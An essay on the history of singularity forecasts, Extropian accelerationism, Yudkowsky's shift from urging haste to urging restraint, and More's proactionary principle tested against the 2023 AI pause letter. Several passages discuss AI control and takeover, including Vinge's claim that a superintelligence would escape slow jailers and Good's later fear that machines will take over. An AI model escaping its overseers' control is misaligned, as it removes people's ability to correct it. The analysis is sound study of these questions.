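# Accelerationism and inevitability: what follows from forecasts of a technological singularity

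## What did singularity forecasts say, and how did a forecast become advice?

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world faster and further than people can foresee. In the best-known version, machines that can design better machines improve themselves repeatedly, a process called an intelligence explosion. The British mathematician I. J. Good described this process in the 1960s. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the singularity its usual definition in 1993.

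Predictions of this kind have come with advice from the beginning. Some forecasters held that nobody could stop the singularity. Some held that people should hurry it along, because delay would cost lives and because attempts to hold the technology back would fail or do harm. Accelerationism here means the view that people should bring about advanced AI and related technology faster than would otherwise happen. (The older political use of the word, for the idea of hastening capitalism's development in order to transform society, names a different doctrine.)

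### Good's argument and its proviso

Good (1916–2009) came to the subject from wartime codebreaking. He joined Alan Turing's section at Bletchley Park in 1941 and two years later helped design the second version of Colossus, an early electronic computer, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*. At the end of the 1950s he evaluated the Perceptron, a simple artificial neural network, for IBM.

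*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) begins its argument for an intelligence explosion by supposing that engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Good thought they could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected science to advance faster than ever before from that stage, with medicine making giant strides every month. He guessed that the date would be 1978, and he thought the project "cheap at the price".

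The famous version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), appeared three years later in the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*. Good based it on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, finished a first draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964, according to his note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could do the same in turn, and the intelligence of man would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

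Good's argument that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow looks close to a proof, but it rests on a definition, which cannot show that anyone is able to build the machine it defines. He made a separate and much weaker argument for that, based on cost. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there is no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but replied that if engineers could build one at all, then "fairly probably" they could get ultraintelligence for double the money.

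Large teams design computers, and a machine cleverer than each member of a team might still not be cleverer than the team. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) used a higher standard than either, defining the intelligence explosion as a chain of events leading, fairly rapidly, from human-level AI to systems far more capable than biological humanity as a whole. To get that far, each improvement must make the next one easy enough to keep the process going. Good recognised in 1962 that this might fail. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he called it "odds on" that no ceiling exists, and he noted that a brain above a certain size, real or artificial, might run into insuperable problems of organisation.

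Good's proviso about docility is odd because it relies on the machine to tell people how to control it, which helps only if the machine is already disposed to be helpful. James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who researched Good's life for a book on the dangers of AI, complains that people who quote the passage nearly always omit the proviso (*Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from the book). For example, organism.earth's collection *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* ends the sentence at "need ever make", where Good had a comma, so his promise no longer appears to depend on control.

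Barrat's other complaint is about Good's opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." This is the first accelerationist conclusion in the literature on the intelligence explosion. Good went beyond saying that such a machine would come, or that it would be useful, and wanted it built early because he thought human survival depended on that.

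Good gave very little argument for this claim. The next sentence of his introduction is already about the need to understand the human brain, and most of the paper concerns neural circuitry, recall and the physical basis of meaning. By his table of contents, the part on ultraintelligent machines and their value takes up about four pages of more than fifty. Barrat reconstructs Good's reasoning from the period and from his life. On this account, the arms race, war and pollution looked too hard for unaided human thought, and Good had already seen computing machines help to defeat one mortal threat. This is Barrat's explanation rather than Good's, but it is plausible and fits Good's remark that the machines would create social problems but might also solve them, along with the problems "created by microbes and men".

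In the paper, Good forecast that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. This was a modest claim, and it turned out to be wrong. He did not say that the machine was unstoppable. He argued for haste because he thought the machine was needed, and asking for *early* construction would have made no sense if he had thought people could not influence the date.

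### Vinge's definition

The word "singularity" entered this subject through a conversation with John von Neumann that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in the 1950s. They had discussed ever-accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching some "essential singularity" in history beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quoted the recollection but thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence the essence of the singularity, which he described as the point at which "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

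Vinge expected so sharp a break because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems and sometimes make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can simulate possibilities in their heads, and so can solve many problems thousands of times faster. A greater intelligence would speed up that simulation again, and could work on creating still greater intelligence on a still shorter time scale. Vinge saw four ways of getting there: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. This variety made him more confident, as did the steady improvement of computer hardware. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

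He also described how he could be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most people supposed, or if philosophical objections to machine minds are sound, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed to continue it. The period would look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

An intelligence explosion is something that machines would do, while a technological singularity is a limit on what people can predict, so it is more useful to keep the terms apart than to treat them as synonyms, as Muehlhauser and Salamon do. That limit makes it hard to draw advice from the forecast. If our models fail at the singularity, it is hard to see how anybody could be confident that what lies beyond it is desirable. Good had written that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way", and he still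 expected it to save us. The two are not strictly inconsistent, since a patient may reasonably accept an operation whose results nobody can describe in detail, but the confidence needs some basis other than a description of the outcome.

Vinge did not share that confidence. He thought Good had captured the runaway but missed its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also doubted that it would be docile. Anyone held captive by jailers who think a million times more slowly would find a way out, he argued, and rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable than unrestricted competitors. He counted human extinction among the possible results and said he would have been more comfortable if all this were a thousand years away. Even so, he held that the singularity, if possible at all,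 was certain, because competition would defeat any ban. In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the version he gave at a symposium sponsored by NASA, he asks whether people can avoid such progress and, if not, whether they can guide events so as to survive, but he does not ask whether they should hurry it.

### Good's change of mind

Good's later view was closer to Vinge's than to his own opening sentence. The clearest evidence is a short autobiography that Good submitted when he received the Computer Pioneer Award in 1998. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant of many years, gave Barrat a copy when Barrat visited Virginia Tech, where Good had taught, after Good's death in 2009. Writing in the third person, Good quoted the sentence about survival, described it as his words during the Cold War, and added that he now suspected "extinction" should replace "survival". He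 wrote that international competition meant we cannot prevent the machines from taking over, and he called people lemmings.

The evidence for Good's reversal is one private document that one author, Barrat, has quoted. The IEEE Computer Society lists Good as a recipient of the award in 1998, but its published profile of him does not contain the passage, and Barrat says that nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony. Still, there is no particular reason to doubt the passage. Barrat quotes it at length and explains how he got it, and it sounds like Good, down to the closing joke that man will probably construct the *deus ex machina* in his own image, which also appears in the 1965 introduction. Good wrote only that he "suspects" the word should change, which is weaker than a settled prediction of doom.

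Barrat calls Good's change of mind a U-turn. Good did reverse his view on haste, but his view of the dangers changed more gradually. In 1962 he already wanted there to be, sooner or later, only one such machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. He added the proviso about docility in 1965. In the abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he stressed both the promise and the dangers and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. One reading is that Good always thought control was necessary and gradually stopped believing that rival nations would achieve it.

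In the 1998 note, Good kept the forecast from his 1965 paper but treated it as almost inevitable and dropped the advice. The only reason he gave was competition between countries. He made no new argument about how the machines would behave, so the note doesn't refute the 1965 paper.

### From forecast to advice

The shift from forecast to advice is easier to follow if we separate four kinds of statement. A forecast is a statement about what will probably happen, such as Good's "more probable than not". An inevitability claim is the stronger statement that a technology will arrive whatever people choose. It may mean that the technology's arrival, its date or its form is fixed. A value claim is a judgement that the result will be good or bad. A recommendation is a statement about what people should do.

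Forecasting a singularity, calling it inevitable, expecting it to be good and recommending haste do not entail one another. In 1965 Good forecast an ultraintelligent machine, hoped it would be good if people could control it, and recommended building it soon, but he did not call it inevitable. Vinge forecast a singularity and called it inevitable, but he feared the result and did not recommend haste. By 1998 Good apparently agreed with Vinge.

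To get from the forecast to the advice, an accelerationist needs several more premises. Written out in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People will probably build machines more intelligent than themselves, and those machines will set off an intelligence explosion.
2. No choice that people or governments could realistically make will prevent this.
3. The result will, on balance, be very good.
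4. Delay therefore has a cost, in lives and welfare that an earlier arrival would have saved.
5. People who want the technology sooner can bring the date forward.
6. An earlier arrival is no more dangerous than a later one, or not by enough to outweigh the cost of delay.
7. So people should hasten the arrival, and broad restraint is futile or harmful.

Neither Good nor Vinge held all of this. Good's early version replaces premise 4 with the more drastic claim that humanity may not survive its other problems without the machine, and it does not need premise 2. Premise 2 mainly concerns whether restraint is futile, and does not by itself give anyone a duty to hasten the technology. It also has to be a claim about whether the technology comes, not when, because if the date were fixed too, premise 5 would be false and hurrying would be as pointless as holding back.

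Most of the disagreement seems to be about premise 6, and Good's paper shows why. He asked for a machine that was both built early and docile. If working out how to make a machine docile takes time, these two demands are in tension, and defending his paper's opening sentence requires some view of how long that work would take compared with building the machine.

The conclusion in line 7 recommends speed and rejects restraint, but steering is a third possible response. Speed means acting to bring the date forward. Restraint means deliberately slowing, pausing or giving up the development of a technology. Steering means influencing the technology's form, the order in which its parts arrive, the safeguards around it or who controls it, rather than its date. One policy may do more than one of these things, since a safeguard can take time to build and a pause on one design can push effort towards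 another. But the aims are different, and a person can think restraint hopeless without favouring speed. Vinge, for example, argued that nobody could prevent the singularity, but added that "we are the initiators", free to set the initial conditions, and admitted that he was not sure which way to push.

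## Why did the Extropians want progress to go faster?

Vinge was unsure whether progress should go faster, but the Extropians, a small movement that grew up in California around the same time, were sure it should. They wanted people to use science and technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing and death, and to do it soon. Max More, a philosopher from Bristol, and Tom W. Bell, who wrote under the name Tom Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. Bell coined the word, which suggests the opposite of entropy, and More later explained it as a metaphor for intelligence, order, vitality and the capacity to improve.

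The two men founded the Extropy Institute in 1990, according to a special report from the Lifeboat Foundation. More (2013), in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, dates the institute's e-mail list to 1991 and its first conference to 1994. The Observer (1995) reported on a group of Extropians crammed into an apartment in Culver City and described a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians. They did much of their arguing on the e-mail list, including a long argument about how to word their principles.

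### More's reasons for speed

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. More included speed in his 1990 definition, writing that transhumanist philosophies seek "the continuation and acceleration of the evolution of intelligent life" beyond its present human form and limitations, through science and technology and guided by life-promoting values. The definition in the Transhumanist FAQ of 2003, which More quotes beside his own, does not mention speed. It affirms only that it is possible and desirable to improve the human condition fundamentally.

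More's case for speed begins with a history of evolution. Self-copying molecules appeared, brains slowly grew more complex, and then people, who can think in concepts, applied science to their own condition and the rate of advance rose sharply. More (1996) wrote in *The Extropian Principles* that Extropians seek "to sustain and quicken" this process. But a process can speed up and still lead somewhere bad, so this history isn't a reason to want it to continue. More seems to have seen the difficulty. When members of the list were looking for a new name for the first principle in August 1996, Eric Watt Forste objected to "boundless evolution" because biologists know "evolution" to be a value-neutral term. More agreed and said he preferred "improvement".

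So the value has to come from what the process delivers, and a longer life was one of the main things the Extropians wanted from it. More called it absurd to accept "natural" limits on lifespan meekly. Somebody who believes that science will cure ageing has a personal interest in the date, because a cure that arrives after his death is no use to him. More thought "biostasis", the preservation of a body or brain until medicine can repair it, was worth examining as an interim measure, and an Extropian who trusted it could wait longer for a cure than one who did not. More did not estimate in the Principles how many people would die because of a delay.

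His recommendations were also milder than his definition. He asked Extropians to encourage support for crucial research and to be among the first to use the results. His stated aim was to "maintain the pace of progress", which is less than accelerating it. He had no government programme in mind, since he thought that no group of experts could understand or control something as complex as an economy, and that free markets spur technological progress. In practice, hastening progress mostly meant leaving people free to experiment.

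This part of the position is weakest on risk. From 1996 onwards More favoured careful and cautious development of powerful technologies, but he also favoured "surging ahead", and he gave no rule for cases where caution would slow progress. He did hold that individuals should be free to judge the risks of self-experimentation for themselves and should take responsibility for the outcome. That principle is reasonable for an untested memory drug, but it does not extend to a technology whose failure would harm people who never agreed to the experiment, and a machine more intelligent than humans might well be such a technology. In 2004 More took up the question of who should bear the burden of proof, with his proactionary principle.

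### How the principles changed

Max More revised the Extropian Principles repeatedly, and most of the revisions made them calmer. The first principle in version 2.01, dated August 1992 and preserved on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, was "boundless expansion". It covered the search for more intelligence, wisdom and "personal power", an unlimited lifespan, and expansion into the universe and "infinite existence". By version 2.6, of January 1996, More had replaced "personal power" with "effectiveness" and "infinite existence" with "advancing without end".

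Version 2.6 of the Extropian Principles had five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order, meaning order that arises without central planning, as in a free market.

More posted the first draft of *Extropian Principles 3.0* in September 1998, asking the list for criticism and saying that he wanted a slightly more sober style (More 1998). The final text had seven principles instead of five. "Perpetual progress" replaced boundless expansion, "practical optimism" replaced dynamic optimism, and self-direction and rational thinking were new. At first More meant to keep spontaneous order and make it more openly pro-market, since support for markets set Extropians apart from other transhumanists. But by 21 October he had replaced it with "open society", a principle that favours free speech, experiment and the rule of law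 and commits nobody to a particular economic system.

More explained the two changes of name in October 2000, after a member of the list accused him of political correctness, a suggestion he found "quite annoying". He wrote that he had replaced "boundless expansion" with "perpetual progress" because the old name had sounded to many people like growth for growth's sake and made them think of paving over the universe, while the new one emphasized improvement. He had changed "dynamic optimism" to "practical optimism" to stress doing things over hoping and wishing.

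That second change began in September 1998, when Dan Fabulich, a member of the list, said that he consistently had to explain the phrase "dynamic optimism" to people and would prefer "critical optimism". More answered that he had chosen "dynamic" to contrast with "passive", because he wanted to rule out a "sit-back-and-wait kind of optimism". Two days later More proposed "practical optimism", which kept the same idea.

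More (2003) went further in the same direction in version 3.11 of *Principles of Extropy*. He wrote about what "extropy" means rather than what "Extropians" believe, and invited readers to accept, change or reject each principle separately. The lifespan he hoped for went from "unlimited" in 1996 to "indefinite" in 1998 and "open-ended" in 2003. In the earlier versions, Extropians answered those who say enough is enough with "Forward! Upward! Outward!" In 2003, More had them propose trying again with a fresh approach.

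### Inevitable, or willed?

More says that transhumanists stress the possibility and desirability of progress, "not its inevitability". He wrote this more than twenty years after the movement began, and founders often tidy up their past, so the early texts are better evidence. They mostly support his claim. In 1996 he wrote that dynamic optimism is incompatible with passive faith, by which he meant confidence that some outside force, such as God, the state or extraterrestrials, will solve our problems. He objected that such faith makes people passive by promising progress as a gift. Belief in a law of history that guarantees progress would have the same defect, though it could still be true. In the introduction to *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998), "inevitability" refers to ageing and death, and More challenges it.

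Some of the wording suggests the opposite. In every version from 1996 to 2003, More stated as a fact that technological and social development continue to accelerate. In 1996 he predicted enormous changes "that we can use" to expand our opportunities and abilities. In 1998 and 2003 he wrote that the changes "will" expand them, so the benefit no longer seemed to depend on what anybody did. The change from "can" to "will" is weak evidence, since More also put more stress on action in the same revision. Still, a forecast of change very easily becomes a promise of good results, even when the writer rejects that promise.

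The singularity had only a small place in the principles. In 1996 More wrote that accelerating development was leading, "in the eyes of some of us", to a singularity, but he dropped the sentence in version 3.0. He was sceptical himself at the time. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's singularity from More and other writers and scientists, several of them regulars in Extropian discussions.

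More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that much more intelligent machines would follow quickly, since humans already have human-level intelligence and have not yet worked out how to raise it. A mind that merely thought faster would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. He also doubted that a superintelligence could transform the world in days or weeks, because it would need money and the cooperation of people and firms that move at their own speed. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity gains began to appear, and that the gains came as companies reorganised their work.

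More advocated using science to accelerate the move to a posthuman condition in the same year that he expressed doubt that there would be a singularity. His advice came from his values, and he could have given it even with a much more modest forecast. Showing that an intelligence explosion is unlikely is therefore not enough to refute the Extropian position. But More's confidence in decentralised experiment seems to depend on having time to correct mistakes, which a surge spread over decades would leave.

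Hanson himself objected that a mind able to redesign itself might not set off an intelligence explosion. If researchers make the easiest improvements first, each later improvement is harder, and a mind that gets better at redesigning itself may only keep pace with the growing difficulty. He noted that computers had for decades made engineers much more capable without speeding up Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip.

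Other contributors worried about how the idea of a singularity affected people who believed in it. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist quoted by the writer Damien Broderick, thought the most dangerous version was the one in which humanity turns into something unknowable, because people come to see it as destiny and feel helpless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well.

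### Yudkowsky's case for haste

More claims that no transhumanist believes in genuine inevitability, the kind that people often attribute to Hegel and Marx. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a contributor to Hanson's collection, came very close. Then a teenager, he argued forcefully for the singularity on the Extropians' list, and his first "fact" about it was "It happens to everyone and it will happen to us." He wrote that every primitive race passes through savagery, civilisation and science into singularity unless it destroys itself on the way. One race in a thousand might stay on the brink for long, he thought, but no deliberate action would make humanity that race, and trying would only make another dead world more likely. He had no evidence for this, since nobody has observed another civilisation, and he admitted that by "fact" he meant something like an informed guess.

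He thought the singularity was bound to come unless humanity died first, but that people could make it come sooner. His T-shirts read "Singularity 2005", which he explained was a target date, not a prediction.

Yudkowsky wanted to hurry because people were dying in the meantime. His 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity* protested against a death rate of 150,000 people a day. He also held that problems are hard only for a given level of intelligence, and that a large enough increase in intelligence makes any problem obvious. If that is right, building a greater intelligence is the quickest way to cure any disease, and each day of delay means another day's deaths. But the premise is too strong. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, pointed out in Hanson's collection that computer scientists have proved some problems to have no efficient solution, so even a dominant AI could not solve them in practice.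 Ageing may not be one of those problems, but Yudkowsky's general claim doesn't show that intelligence alone could solve it.

Yudkowsky also argued that going slowly was more dangerous than going fast. He expected the first enhanced minds to disrupt society in the period before the singularity. In the same period, nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, would threaten a war worse than a nuclear one. He thought a quick singularity through AI would avoid this period.

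Around 2000, Yudkowsky turned these convictions into a programme. He wrote *The Singularitarian Principles* for people willing to work towards the singularity and *The Plan to Singularity* on how to reach it. He also helped to found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, whose first aim was to hasten the arrival of such an AI. He wanted one particular machine as soon as possible, whereas the Extropians had wanted progress in general to go faster and left it to free individuals to decide how.

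### The argument he gave up

In 1998 Yudkowsky reasoned that he could not work out the ultimate good himself, but that a superintelligence would be better able to work it out, more likely to act on it and better equipped to bring it about. He could therefore aim at greater intelligence and leave the question of what is good to that intelligence. If the singularity were evil, he thought, the new minds would see that too and stop. If they exterminated humanity, their reasons would be so compelling that any human with the same intelligence would agree. He told readers that if he had to choose between humanity and the singularity, he would side with the singularity.

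Yudkowsky acknowledged that this alarming conclusion assumed that questions of morality are questions of truth. If morality were instead an arbitrary product of evolution, he wrote, he "could be suicidally wrong". As a safety precaution, he also advised programmers not to impose arbitrary goals on an AI, whatever its purpose, because such goals can take on unintended meanings. If a machine's thinking went wrong, he argued, it would keep pursuing an imposed goal, but it would become inert if its goals rested only on logic.

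The argument also assumes that a mind which knows what is good will want to do it. Bostrom denied this in the same collection, calling it a mistake to think that a sufficiently intelligent being will "revolt" against its goals and choose worthier ones. He thought such a tendency might at most be a law of human psychology, which a superintelligence need not share. A superintelligence could devote itself to turning the universe into park benches, though Bostrom found it hard to imagine why anybody would build one that did.

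Yudkowsky later came round to this view. On his website he asks readers to imagine offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse, because he does not want to kill people and can foresee what he would do after taking it. In the same way, a mind able to modify itself precisely will tend to keep its original motives, since it judges each proposed change by the motives it has at the time. The goals of the first mind smart enough to improve itself may then determine the future. In 1998 he had expected intelligence to correct a mind's goals, but on his later view a mind uses its intelligence to pursue the goals it already has. The argument supports only a tendency, and it applies best to a machine that has definite goals and can foresee how a change would affect them. It still defeats the 1998 case for haste, which needed a good outcome to be close to automatic.

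Yudkowsky described this mistake in a series of autobiographical posts in 2008, now on the discussion site LessWrong. He wrote that when he was younger he had assumed any superintelligence would discover what was right and do it. By his account, around 2000, while he still held that belief, he began to plan as a precaution for the possibility that there was no objective morality for a machine to find. Trying to say what the machine should do in that case gradually convinced him that somebody had to solve the problem beforehand.

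The institute changed its purpose along with him. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The paper starts from Good's forecast, which had once seemed a reason to hurry.

Yudkowsky still believed that an intelligence explosion was possible, and he had no reason to think the daily deaths mattered less. He gave up only the belief that intelligence brings good goals with it. This reversed his advice, because he now thought that the builders of an early machine would not yet know how to make it safe. He has since called for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, which would make little sense if, as he wrote in 1998, no deliberate action could hold it off.

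## What does the proactionary principle demand of anyone who wants restraint?

Max More's proactionary principle of 2004 requires anyone who wants to restrict a technology to justify the restriction and count the benefits that people would lose by it. The Extropian Principles had lacked such a rule for cases where caution would slow progress. More meant it to replace the precautionary principle, which governments had been writing into environmental agreements since the 1980s. Strict versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on the innovator.

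### The rule More wanted to replace

The precautionary principle has no agreed wording. In *The Proactionary Principle*, More traced it to the German *Vorsorgeprinzip* and found three elements in every version: a possible harm to people or the environment, scientific uncertainty about cause and effect, and permission to take precautions anyway. Otherwise the versions differ widely. The Rio Declaration of 1992 covers only threats of "serious or irreversible damage" and says only that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration, from the late 1990s, covers any threat of harm and puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity.

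The Rio version is easy to accept, since people buy fire insurance without proof that a fire will happen. The Wingspread version is much stricter, and most of More's complaints fit it better than Rio. He objected that the precautionary principle assumes the worst about a technology but assumes that doing without it is harmless. He also argued that the principle distracts people from established dangers, such as infection and hunger, and ignores the harm that restrictions do by keeping people poorer. He preferred the common law, which holds people liable for the injuries they cause in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was.

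The legal scholar Cass Sunstein took a similar objection further, as Holbrook and Briggle (2013) report in *Knowing and acting*. Precautions create risks of their own, so a rule against taking risks forbids the precautions too. Strict drug testing protects patients from harmful drugs but also keeps some patients from getting good drugs they need, so strong precaution seems to rule out both testing strictly and not doing so. The same problem arises with advanced AI if building it might cause a disaster and not building it might leave people to die of diseases it could have cured.

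Sunstein's argument is good against the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle, but weak against a version that weighs costs. The European Commission's policy of 2000, for example, requires precautionary measures to be proportionate, subject to cost-benefit analysis and kept under review. Sunstein's argument also does not support More's alternative. If permission and restriction both carry risks, we have a reason to compare them, but not yet a reason to presume in favour of permission.

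### From seven points to ten

The proactionary principle came out of the Vital Progress Summit, which the Extropy Institute held in February 2004. More's wife, the artist and designer Natasha Vita-More, chaired the summit, and the keynote speakers included Ray Kurzweil, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey and the science journalist Ronald Bailey. More's examples at the time were pesticides, chlorine, genetically modified crops and medical biotechnology. A mistake with technologies like these can kill many people, but the survivors can still correct it.

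The 2004 text has a short summary and seven numbered points. More rewrote it the next year. The July version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), mentions "nine component principles" but lists ten, apparently by mistake. In November, More sent the Extropians' mailing list an "almost-final" version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), also with ten. He merged the rule about putting proven threats first into a longer list of priorities, and added a component asking decision makers to respect the different weights people place on their values.

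In the 2004 version of the proactionary principle, the value of innovation implied "imperatives when restrictive measures are proposed", so all the duties fell on those doing the restricting. In the 2005 revision, it implied responsibilities for anyone deciding "whether and how to develop, deploy, or restrict" a technology, which includes the developers. The command to "protect" people's freedom to experiment became advice to give their freedom to learn, innovate and advance "a high priority". Under the revision, decision makers must also set a date for reconsidering each decision.

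Every version of the principle says that freedom to innovate is valuable and that "the burden of proof therefore belongs to those who propose restrictive measures". That inference is too quick, because many things are valuable without creating a presumption in their favour that holds against every kind of risk. More also never says how strong the proof must be, so the principle could require those who want restraint to make a better case than their opponents, or to be nearly certain. More (2006) called the principle "neither inherently biased against innovation nor against caution", but putting the burden of proof on one side is a bias, though perhaps a sensible one. He has since acknowledged that the principle starts from a presumption in favour of freedom to innovate.

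### Testing a moratorium

The open letter of March 2023 makes a good test case. It urged all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. More than 1,100 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak (Kahn, 2023). If a government proposed to enforce such a pause, we could apply the proactionary principle's ten components of November 2005 to the proposal in order.

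1. **Freedom to innovate.** The government has to make the case for the pause, and the laboratories do not have to show that their next models are safe.
2. **Objective methods.** The government must publish its forecasts and how it made them, choose disinterested experts and appoint a devil's advocate. This is awkward for AI, because many of the people who know the most about the newest systems work for the companies that build them.
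3. **Comprehensiveness.** It must estimate what people lose if later models bring medical or scientific benefits six months late. It must also ask what the laboratories would do instead, such as moving their training abroad. The pause leaves existing models in use, which keeps the cost down.
4. **Openness.** It must take into account the interests of everyone affected. If the danger is a global one, that is everybody.
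5. **Simplicity.** A limit on training runs does fairly well here, provided that officials can tell which model would be "more powerful".
6. **Priorities.** Risks to human life come first, which favours the pause. Immediate threats also come before distant ones, and proven threats before hypothetical ones, which counts against it. Irreversible harms come before passing ones, which favours it again.
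7. **Proportionality.** The government may consider restrictions only if the possible harm has "both significant probability and severity". It must then discount the harm by how well people could adapt to it, and keep the measure in proportion.
8. **Trade-offs.** People should be able to make their own trade-offs where feasible, and here it mostly isn't. Nobody can opt out of a global disaster, and a dying patient can't opt out of a pause.
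9. **Symmetry.** Deaths from ageing count as fully as deaths from a machine. A government that would pay to deflect an asteroid with one chance in a thousand of hitting the Earth should also take a one-in-a-thousand risk from AI seriously.
10. **Renewal.** A six-month limit satisfies this almost by definition.

Most of these are reasonable demands that a careful government could meet. The outcome depends on the sixth and seventh, and those can be judged only after someone has either estimated the probability or refused to.

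### Scoring an irreversible catastrophe

More's appeal to the common law offers a way to set out the problem. Under Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle*, a post welcoming the new rule in 2004, a reader named Stephen Gordon pointed to the test for negligence that Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947. A person should take a precaution if its burden is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. A pause rarely removes a risk altogether, so the probability that matters is the amount by which the pause reduces it. The pause is then worth having if

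*reduction in probability × loss > cost of the pause*

Suppose, for illustration, that the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive and that the pause would lead to a million deaths by delaying benefits. The expected number of lives saved would equal the number lost if the pause lowered the probability of catastrophe by one in 8,000. The wording of the principle allows at least three ways to treat an unknown probability, and they lead to different answers.

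If a hypothetical risk counts for nothing until somebody proves it, the left side of the inequality is zero and the moratorium fails, however large the loss. The principle's priority for "known and proven threats" suggests such a rule. That rule is sensible for choosing between cleaning up a water supply and banning a chemical that might be harmless, but it is a bad rule for extinction, because conclusive proof would come too late to use.

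The demand for "significant probability" suggests a threshold instead, though More does not say where it lies. If it were one per cent, a system with a 0.9 per cent chance of killing everybody would escape restriction, although the expected loss is 72 million lives. The threshold does at least stop people from blocking a technology by imagining an unlikely disaster.

The third way is to take the best available estimate of the probability and multiply it by the size of the harm. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* defines a risk's probability as "the best current subjective estimate" of it, so not knowing a frequency doesn't excuse anyone from giving a number. More's instruction to prefer the measure with "the highest expectation value" and his priority for irreversible harms both support this reading. It seems to me the best of the three for a catastrophe nobody can survive, but it doesn't settle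 the matter in favour of the pause. Even if AI is dangerous, a six-month delay might not make it safer, and might even raise the risk. More's burden of proof is fair on this narrower point, and those who want a moratorium should have to explain how it would reduce the danger.

*Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued for a low estimate of the risk by citing failed prophecies, such as a forecast that 75 per cent of animal species would be extinct before 2000. The poor record of doom forecasts is some evidence for this. But nobody would be left to look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so the record of those predictions would look the same whether the risk had been small or fairly large.

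### The principle without inevitability

None of the ten components depends on a claim that technological progress is inevitable, and More's argument assumes that restrictions can stop it. He warned that progress "would have ground to a halt" if earlier generations had applied the precautionary principle widely, leaving them without X-rays or clean water. He thought it urgent to replace that principle because treaties already contained it.

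Two of More's remarks come closer to a claim of inevitability. He wrote that stagnation is not "a realistic or worthy option", and only "worthy" is a value judgement. More (2006) also argued that regulation would do little about military or terrorist uses of nanotechnology, because no terrorist will submit a device to a regulator for approval. Here he was claiming that some restrictions are ineffective, which is much weaker than claiming that the technology is bound to come. A supporter of restraint has to answer that claim case by case.

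The principle also doesn't require anyone to speed up technological development. It governs what people must show to justify a restriction, and anyone who leaves inventors alone complies with it. An accelerationist who wants subsidies or a crash programme needs a further argument.

### Kelly's test by use, and Fuller's welfare state

Inevitability is more explicit in the version by Kevin Kelly, a technology writer. *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, published on his site The Technium, reduces More's ten components to five: anticipation, continuous assessment, ranking risks (including natural ones), quick compensation for harm, and redirection rather than prohibition. Kelly says that bans have only moved most technologies elsewhere or into another niche. Bans on genetically modified food sent the crops to other continents, and the ban on nuclear weapons has not eliminated them.

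His examples support a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. He concedes that bans displaced technologies temporarily, and a moratorium is meant only to cause a temporary delay. He also wants DDT used in homes against malaria instead of sprayed on crops from the air, which surely requires someone to stop the aerial spraying.

Kelly's stronger argument is that early tests reveal a technology's direct effects, but the worst problems often come from wide use. People worried that the first cars might explode or that the brakes might fail, but did not foresee smog, traffic jams or sprawling suburbs. If only use reveals such effects, nobody can meet a rule that requires proof of safety beforehand. Kelly therefore recommends trying a new idea immediately and continuing to test it for as long as it exists.

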